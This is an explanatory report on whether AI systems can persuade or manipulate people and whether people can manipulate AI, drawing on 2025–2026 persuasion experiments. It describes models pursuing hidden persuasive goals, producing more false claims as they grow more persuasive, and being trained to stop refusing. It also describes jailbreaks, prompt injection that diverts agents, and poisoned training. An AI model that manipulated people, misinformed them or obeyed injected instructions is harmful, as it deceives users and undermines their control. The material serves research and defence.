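# Can AI manipulate almost anyone, and can people manipulate AI?

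## What would it mean for an AI to manipulate almost anyone, or to be manipulated?

An AI system can change what a person believes or does by talking to them, and a person can change what an AI system does by talking to it or by planting text where the system will read it. Could a sufficiently capable AI persuade, manipulate or deceive almost anyone, and could people steer such a system with their own words?

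Whether AI can manipulate almost anyone matters because a program without a body needs people, or machines that people have connected to it, to act in the physical world. An AI that could win people over could act through them, and it might not need many. The 2026 forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could back a range of human proxies and concentrate on those who made progress, or could start with the head of a single AI company. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a more diffuse risk, that widely used persuasive systems could change what people read and hear so much that humanity loses control of its own future.

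Whether people can manipulate AI matters because anyone who manipulates an AI can use its abilities. For example, a thief who found the right words could get help from an assistant that has access to its user's email and bank account.

### Language models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Most of the AI systems at issue run on large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its "weights") that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they first show the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. For text, the network's task is to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of information but has no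 settled way of responding to users.

Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Developers give it sample answers to imitate, then reward outputs that human raters like and penalise those they dislike. This makes models more helpful, but it can also teach them to flatter, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, because flattery pleases raters.

Written instructions can steer the model further without changing its weights. A company that deploys a model usually puts instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and a few lines there can change the model's behavior considerably. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal to pursue in conversations with volunteers. One system prompt told the model to use particular manipulative tactics,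 while another told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The model was most manipulative when instructed to manipulate, so we can't say how manipulative a model is without specifying its instructions.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests, and others are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers' success rate had been falling by early 2026 but was still relatively high.

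Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. This can work because the system prompt, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as text. Training teaches the model which text to obey, but doesn't guarantee that it will obey only that text.

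Safeguards also affect how AI can influence people, because developers can train a model to refuse to argue for certain things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked several companies' then-recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak. When a model does refuse, someone who manipulates it into complying can then use it to manipulate other people.

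### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to get a result. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation.

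King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI that gives someone the facts for a sound healthcare choice with one that uses fear to press them into a harmful choice. The first persuades by fair means and the second manipulates. An AI that falsely told the same patient that a doctor had approved a treatment would be deceiving them.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. Each account misses some cases. A teenager who persistently nags a parent for a new phone deceives nobody, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, instead of saying that 10% die, has told the truth in the way more likely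 to secure consent. Whether that counts as manipulation is still disputed.

Writers also define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. A wider sense that includes manipulation fits the evidence better, since an AI in an experiment may use fair and unfair means in the same conversation. Burtell and Woodside also count unintended influence as persuasion. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him of that.

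Threats and bribes add to the confusion. Akbulut and colleagues count forcibly narrowing someone's options as coercion, which is neither persuasion nor manipulation. But people who argue about superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best human persuaders, often have different methods in mind. One side includes blackmail, bribery and forged evidence, while the other imagines ordinary talk that always works and finds that idea absurd.

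These distinctions affect how to interpret the experiments, because researchers usually measure whether people were influenced and much less often why. Akbulut and colleagues called their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant might have responded to the fair arguments in a conversation and not to the manipulative ones. They counted manipulative tactics separately and found that using more of them did not consistently predict success. Linch (2026) says in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that studies before mid-2026 typically recorded only what people said they believed. A headline about AI manipulating thousands of people will often rest on evidence that they reported somewhat different opinions after a chat.

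### Three readings of "almost anyone"

"AI can persuade almost anyone" can mean that the average person's views shift a little, that a large share of people change their minds, or that for nearly every person, some approach would work. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Most experiments report the average effect on people's opinions. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let some of them talk to an AI, and compare their answers with those of a control group. The difference in average agreement is the percentage-point shift. Simon describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which the shift was about 10 points, and likens this to a person who walks into a bar mildly against beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. The comparison is fair only if everyone moved by a similar amount, which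 can't be determined from an average.

Take ten invented people, nine of whom start at 40 on the scale and one at 0, and suppose that a control group would not have moved at all. Their average is 36. Three quite different outcomes all raise it to 46:

| What happens | Average before | Average after | People above 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten move up 10 points | 36 | 46 | 0 |
| The person at 0 moves to 100; nobody else moves | 36 | 46 | 1 |
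| Four people at 40 move up 35, four fall 10, two stay put | 36 | 46 | 4 |

In the first outcome, the AI has influenced everyone but converted no one. In the second, it has completely converted one person in ten and had no effect on the rest. In the third, it has won over four people and driven another four further away. The last column matters most for a referendum. If the concern is a lone guard with a key, it matters whether that guard resembles the person converted in the second row.

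The share of people a conversation persuades is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Economists use a "persuasion rate", which is roughly the share of people a message gets to do something, among those not already inclined to do it. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that one commonly used version of this figure does not generally give the rate for any actual population. They also re-examined earlier research and found that effects differed greatly between people. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) considers a school curriculum that barely changes students' political attitudes. Perhaps few students were open to persuasion, which would suggest a limit on how many people any persuader could move. Or perhaps many were open to it and the curriculum persuaded only a few of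 them, in which case a better persuader might move more.

The most ambitious claim is that an approach exists for nearly everyone, and a trial of a single approach is weak evidence for or against it. Suppose that ten sales pitches each work on a different tenth of the population. Any one of them, tested alone, would persuade only 10% of people and seem weak, but a persuader who knew which pitch to use on whom would persuade everybody. Believers in superpersuasion reason roughly that no single preacher or salesman works on most people, but most people may be susceptible to someone. However, even if an effective approach exists for a given person, nobody may be able to find it, especially in one conversation where each failed attempt puts the target on guard.

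### What a claim has to specify

Even if "almost anyone" is clearly defined, the question is incomplete until we specify what the AI is trying to get people to believe or do. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* supposes that five minutes would be enough for an AI to convince someone that 2 + 2 = 4, but not to get them to kill their grandmother. Requests for a vote, a donation or a password fall between those extremes, as does the request in the AI-box game, in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The same post warns against assuming that intelligence makes up for any handicap. For example, a vastly superhuman chess program playing with half its pieces would lose to a mediocre human.

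A definition of manipulation also needs to specify how much time the manipulator has. Of the seven experiments on AI influence that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, two used a single piece of static text, and the longest session given in minutes lasted thirty. Linch recounts a 2026 contest in which AI systems beat professional persuaders, with 8 to 15 minutes allowed to change a person's mind. Friends, by contrast, can influence each other for years. But a long study can still involve little persuasion. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue about universal basic income when an opening arose. Even in the third of participants whose usual chats promised the most openings, the treatment produced fewer than two persuasive conversations per person on average. How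 long the effect lasts is a separate question, since a person may agree during a conversation and return to old habits the next day.

How much the persuader knows about the target may also matter. A stranger's chatbot starts out knowing nothing about the target, while a companion app may hold months of confidences. Burtell and Woodside cite research in which users of the companion chatbot Replika quickly became comfortable sharing intimate details of their lives. Criminals can also research a target beforehand. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a fraudulent email that a model wrote using an AI-written profile of its target.

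Finally, anyone making a claim about manipulation has to specify whether the target can consult anyone else. Someone who must decide alone and at once is more vulnerable than someone who can ask a colleague and sleep on it. Bengio and colleagues list exposure to competing viewpoints among the reasons influence could be weaker in ordinary life than in the laboratory. A claim about a lone guard therefore does not carry over to a committee, or a claim about one committee to a country with newspapers and rival chatbots.

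### Three ways to manipulate an AI

Some of this vocabulary applies fairly easily to machines. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers how AI agents influence one another, defines persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target works into its own reasoning, and deception as feeding it false premises. A user who wears down a chatbot's refusal with a plausible story is doing much what a confidence trickster does to a person. Other attacks have no obvious human counterpart. For example, *levels of superpersuasion* notes that someone who knows a model's weights can construct harmless-looking inputs that produce a specific output. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended while someone searches for such inputs.

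"Manipulating an AI" also covers three things that differ greatly in scale. The smallest is getting one answer that the safeguards should have blocked, and the attack ends once the AI gives it. How serious this is depends on what the answer contains and whether the trick works again. A universal jailbreak, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, is far more valuable to an attacker than a trick that happens to work once.

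An attacker can gain more by diverting an agent from its task, because the agent can act. A hijacked assistant can forward documents, buy things or alter code with the permissions its user gave it. The attacker doesn't need the model to write anything it would normally refuse to write, since forwarding a document is an ordinary task. The harm comes from doing it for the wrong person, so a filter that looks for dangerous content could easily miss it.

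The largest manipulation of an AI is changing its goals, so that it keeps pursuing the attacker's ends without further prompting. Conversation alone can do this only to a limited extent, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A model that adopts a strange goal in one chat starts the next without it, unless the system carries over notes or memories. A lasting change usually requires access to training. An insider could secretly tamper with the process, or a developer could unknowingly train on feedback from hostile users. Because every copy of a model shares the same weights, such a change affects everyone who uses it.

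## How do today's AI systems compare with skilled human persuaders?

In typed conversations about political issues, today's AI systems change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. The best evidence is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They collected 18,978 conversations, each an attempt to persuade one of 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four experiments, which means they published their plans before collecting the data, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards to suit the result.

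### A contest between AI and human experts

The first three experiments shared a design. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, each worded to include its main drawback. One was that Britain should keep the monarchy despite its cost to taxpayers. The rating was the average of their answers to three questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. Software then paired each participant at random with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The two took turns typing messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant then answered the same questions again.

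A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. People's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice, and subtracting the control group's change removes that drift from the results.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed all of them to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked best in earlier research.

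The human persuaders came from four groups. The first were ordinary people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The second were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific users, whom the researchers invited after a three-week elimination tournament. The third were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them had been world champions. The debaters picked the ten proposals by voting for those they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of the last three groups could win £1,000.

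| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Average shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points on average, 4.6 points more than the debaters did. That gap was larger than the 3.6 points between the debaters and random laypeople. Skill clearly helped the humans, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the laypeople did. But the experienced canvassers did no better than amateurs who had come through a three-week tournament.

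The AI's lead is large compared with how much human persuaders differ from one another, but it is about five points on a hundred-point scale. That is far from superpersuasion in the sense of being able to talk anybody into anything.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. To improve the human side, they invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A purpose-built tool let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how much each had changed the other person's views, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

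The coached debaters' messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, though, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a loss of half a point to a gain of 2.5. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

Slowing down the AI and shortening its replies worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only about 51 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 points either way.

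The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, and these ratings fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the chat. They also found the slower AI more human-like. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It does suggest that the AI wasn't unusually good at choosing its words. Message for message, it was about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and it won by writing more than five times as much.

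That helps explain the lead, but the lead is still real, because anyone who uses an AI to persuade people will normally let it write at full speed. A single system can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which no debating champion can do.

### How many people did the AI win over?

A few exceptional humans might have matched the AI even if the average human didn't, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately across the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the returning debaters had one from before their coaching and one from after it. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 in the same experiments.

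Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to tell talent from luck, so the statistical method pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average. When the researchers removed that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone could have produced. There was no sign of a human who could beat the AI, although with so few conversations per person, one could have gone unnoticed. The sample also may not have included the most gifted persuaders alive. One of Linch's examples of peak human ability is Bill Clinton discussing politics in person, and a typed chat with a stranger would hardly show what someone like that can do.

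An AI could outperform every human persuader and still fail to persuade many listeners. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human. That is a large shift for a 15-minute conversation about politics, but about half of the opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the proposal.

The 48% also overstates the AI's effect. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale counts as having changed sides, and some people that close to the middle would have crossed it when asked again, whatever they had talked about in between. The comparison with humans is more informative. For every 100 people who started out opposed, the AI ended up with 14 to 24 more supporters than human persuaders did.

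The people who weren't persuaded might still have changed their minds with a different approach or more time, since every AI in these experiments relied heavily on facts and had only one sitting. So the result is closer to a minimum than a maximum for how many people an AI could persuade on questions like these.

The AI's lead over humans held for nearly every kind of participant. The researchers split the participants in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychological traits, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 46 of the 49 resulting groups. It also led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was widest among people who had initially agreed least. It led by 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinion, and by 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. Part of that difference arises because a person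 who starts at 80 has only 20 points left to move. The lead was also slightly wider among people who knew less about the issue.

Most of the change had worn off when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and it doesn't show how quickly the effects faded. A short-lived effect may be enough for a campaign that reaches voters in the final week, but someone hoping to turn a person into a lasting ally would need to keep talking to them.

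### Why earlier experiments found a draw

A year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared AI with human persuaders. It measured the gap with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of people's answers. The pooled g was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

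If people's answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, a g of 0.02 would be a lead of only 0.6 points, and even the top of the interval would be less than three points. The newer experiments found a lead of 8.2 points over ordinary people, so the two results can't come from the same comparison.

They don't, because the AI systems and the format had both changed. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their twelve comparisons involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, now very old models. Seven of the twelve tested a single written message rather than a conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) credits the later results to the combination of frontier models and live conversation.

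That explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis supports it only weakly. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model type, format and topic together, these factors accounted for 82% of that variation, and conversation gave the AI a clear advantage. But they were estimating five effects for these three factors from only twelve results, and they warn that such an analysis may fit noise. It also ranked GPT-3 models above the more capable GPT-4 models, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

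The experiment with the slowed-down AI may help explain the older ties. In five of the seven single-message comparisons, the texts were under 200 words, too short for an AI to pile up facts as it does in a long chat. In the newer experiments, AI lost its lead when it couldn't do that.

### Voters in three elections

People often hold firmer views about candidates than about pension rules. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' preferences shortly before national elections. In late summer 2024, they asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Each person then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the two.

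The effects in the United States were small. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that people in those countries moved about ten points towards the candidate they had liked less.

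These shifts changed some people's stated votes, but mainly outside the United States. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched when asked how they would vote that day. In the American experiment, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Americans had spent years forming opinions of Trump, so a six-minute chat could do little to change them. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, described in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Many people had probably thought much less about that subject. How many people an AI can persuade therefore depends heavily on how settled their opinions already are.

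When the researchers contacted the American participants again a month later, the effects were weaker but still detectable. That fits with the British follow-up, where a little of the effect lasted for months.

The *Nature* study included no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a good canvasser would have done as well as the chatbots. It compared them with political advertising instead. Science in Poland reported that the American effects were about four times as large as those measured for traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The comparison is uneven, because an advertisement gets a few seconds of someone's attention and the chatbot had six minutes. On the other hand, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and it still shifted their views.

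### From opinions to signatures and donations

People can tell a researcher that they have changed their mind without having to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act. Their two preregistered experiments involved 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of farmed pigs. The AI tried to persuade participants to sign a petition, under instructions not to reveal this aim, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and submit the form.

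Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. So in the second experiment, the conversation led at least about one person in five to sign. It made no difference for up to about four in five, who would have signed anyway or still did not sign.

Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. The AI was good at getting sympathetic people to act. That could matter a great deal in politics, where turnout often decides the result, but it is weak evidence that an AI can get people to act against their inclinations.

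The methods that worked best for changing opinions also differed from those that worked best for winning signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the AI eight strategies, such as stirring up emotion, helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, or leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to win signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The best way to win signatures was a combined strategy that let the model choose among the others, with a gain of 23.7 points. Across the eight strategies, success at changing opinions had almost no relationship with success at getting signatures, and the same was true across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. With so few comparisons, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship, but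 an AI's effect on opinions still seems to be a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour.

The petition study had no human persuaders either. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared the AI's effects with those in earlier petition-signing experiments. The AI's effects were similar to those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing, and often larger, but the researchers caution that the earlier studies varied considerably.

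The petition results cast some doubt on the AI's lead over experts. If that lead comes from supplying more facts, and facts don't get people to act, then professionals might be more persuasive when real money is involved. The fourth experiment comparing AI with human experts tested this under conditions that favoured the professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve in practice. Afterwards, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

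The AI again outperformed the human persuaders. In the paper's current version, dated November 2026, people who had talked to the AI gave on average 14.7 pence more of their £1 than people who had talked to a canvasser. The first version, from June, put the lead at 10.8 pence and described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, a comparison Clark repeated in *Import AI 462*. The lead in pence is more reliable than that ratio, which was calculated by dividing by an uncertain number. In the June analysis, the canvassers had raised donations by 6.4 pence over the control group, with a confidence interval from zero to 12.8.

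The donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus they had only just received, and the researchers themselves describe the stakes as low. Giving up 15 pence of that bonus is very different from signing up for a monthly payment, let alone handing over one's savings. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond the opinions people report, but it can't show how that advantage would change if agreeing cost more. The effect was also short-lived. When the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any difference in giving.

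### Conditions that may have helped the AI

The human experts had some advantages in these experiments, including preparation time, generous pay and, for the debaters, a say in the topics. But they had to persuade by typing, which was an unfamiliar medium for them. Debaters usually speak to judges, and canvassers usually meet people face to face, where they can respond to a frown or a glance at the clock.

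The chat rules also slowed the human persuaders down. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who canvasses by text message could paste in prepared answers, which might narrow the gap because the AI's lead depended on how much it wrote and how fast, though the experiments don't show by how much.

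It is less clear that humans would do better in speech or in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and attentive, non-judgmental listening during video calls did not make people more persuasive. This research did not directly compare AI with humans persuading in person, so the question remains open.

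The contests over opinion were also limited to public policy, where people can change their minds without changing anything else in their lives. Some participants had several conversations, but within each experiment these were on different issues, so the AI never tried twice to persuade the same person on the same question. Repeated conversations might build on one another, or people might tire of being argued with.

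Perhaps the most important condition is that the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. This gave the AI a stranger's attention for a quarter of an hour, which most persuaders struggle to get. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique, and both Linch and Tadepalli doubt that the AI's lead in experiments has carried over to ordinary life. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so an AI that out-argues a debating champion may still be less persuasive than someone the listener trusts, such as a sister or a longtime doctor.

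## What makes an AI persuasive, and does it grow with capability?

Today's AI systems seem to persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of relevant information quickly. New training methods and better instructions have made models more persuasive, while making them larger has helped less. Much of the evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. The study compared AI systems with one another to find out what made some more persuasive, and it included no human persuaders.

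The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

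| What changed | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the listener | 0.4 |

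### Size and training

A model's size, measured by the computing power used in its initial training, had a modest effect on how persuasive it was. The leading models shifted opinion by 10.6 points, and each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, doubling the leading models' persuasiveness would take roughly five million times as much computing power.

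Among commercial models, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted it by only 8.6 points. The two GPT-4o versions were the same size and differed only in their post-training, but OpenAI's methods are opaque, so the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

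Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second AI that scores the first one's replies. To build it, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade someone, along with how much each person's opinion had changed. The reward model learned to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method left the persuading model itself unchanged.

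With this help, a small Llama model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. That increase of about 50% is close to the 51% that the researchers report as the largest gain from post-training. For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that it hardly mattered which one it picked. The 51% therefore shows how much someone could improve a weak model, but it is a poor guide to how much more persuasive the best models could become. However, the reward model could only choose among replies that followed the same strategy, and a version that chose between strategies might do better.

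A simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, had no detectable effect. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got the opposite result with 835 Americans who read AI-written texts on ten political questions. They trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments. The second stage increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage, which taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, did not increase the effect further. But the second stage may partly have restored the model's ordinary competence, because the first had taught it to write like a conspiracy website. In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did, which is hard to reconcile with most other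 research.

### Instructions and personal information

Telling a model how to argue made a considerable difference to how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave models one of eight instructions. The plainest, simply to be as persuasive as possible, produced a shift of 8.3 points. An instruction to use facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgement and inviting people to talk about their own experiences).

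Tailoring arguments to the listener helped much less than many people have feared. The researchers gave the model each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no version increased it by more than one point.

An earlier experiment with 900 people produced a far larger figure, but it combines the effect of personal information with the effect of replacing a human with an AI. As Dalmiere and colleagues summarise it, GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. The *Science* study measured the effect of the information alone in a much larger sample, so its estimate is more reliable. It may still understate what an AI could do with richer information, because participants in every condition revealed something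 about themselves as they talked, and a party affiliation is much less revealing than months of private messages.

Both models were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, GPT-4o by 41% and GPT-4.5 by 52%. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes other research in which neither conversation nor customised messages worked better than a single basic argument. When conversation does help, it may again be partly because it leaves room for more facts.

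### More facts, and more false ones

The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and 75% among commercial models. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about replies with many claims, such as their length or how expert they sound, could explain some of the persuasion.

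*Just the Facts* (2026) also found an advantage for facts, in conversations where an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories. Beliefs weakened more when the AI relied on factual argument, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy didn't have the same association. The effect persisted when the researchers halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. A few well-chosen facts may therefore have much of the persuasive effect of many.

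Many of the factual claims that AI models made in the *Science* study were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, found 81% of the claims more accurate than inaccurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also considerably less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

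The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, models that made more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one large Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A likely explanation for the errors is that a model made to produce more and more evidence runs out of good evidence and keeps making claims.

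The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal information would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Someone who wanted only to persuade people would therefore also misinform them, even without asking the model to lie.

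### Do more capable models persuade better?

A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and concluded, more worryingly, that recent gains in general capability had substantially increased political persuasiveness. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

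In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of up to a minute. In an earlier experiment in a similar setting, an older Claude model had done no better than campaign advertisements. That change is the main evidence for the conclusion about capability.

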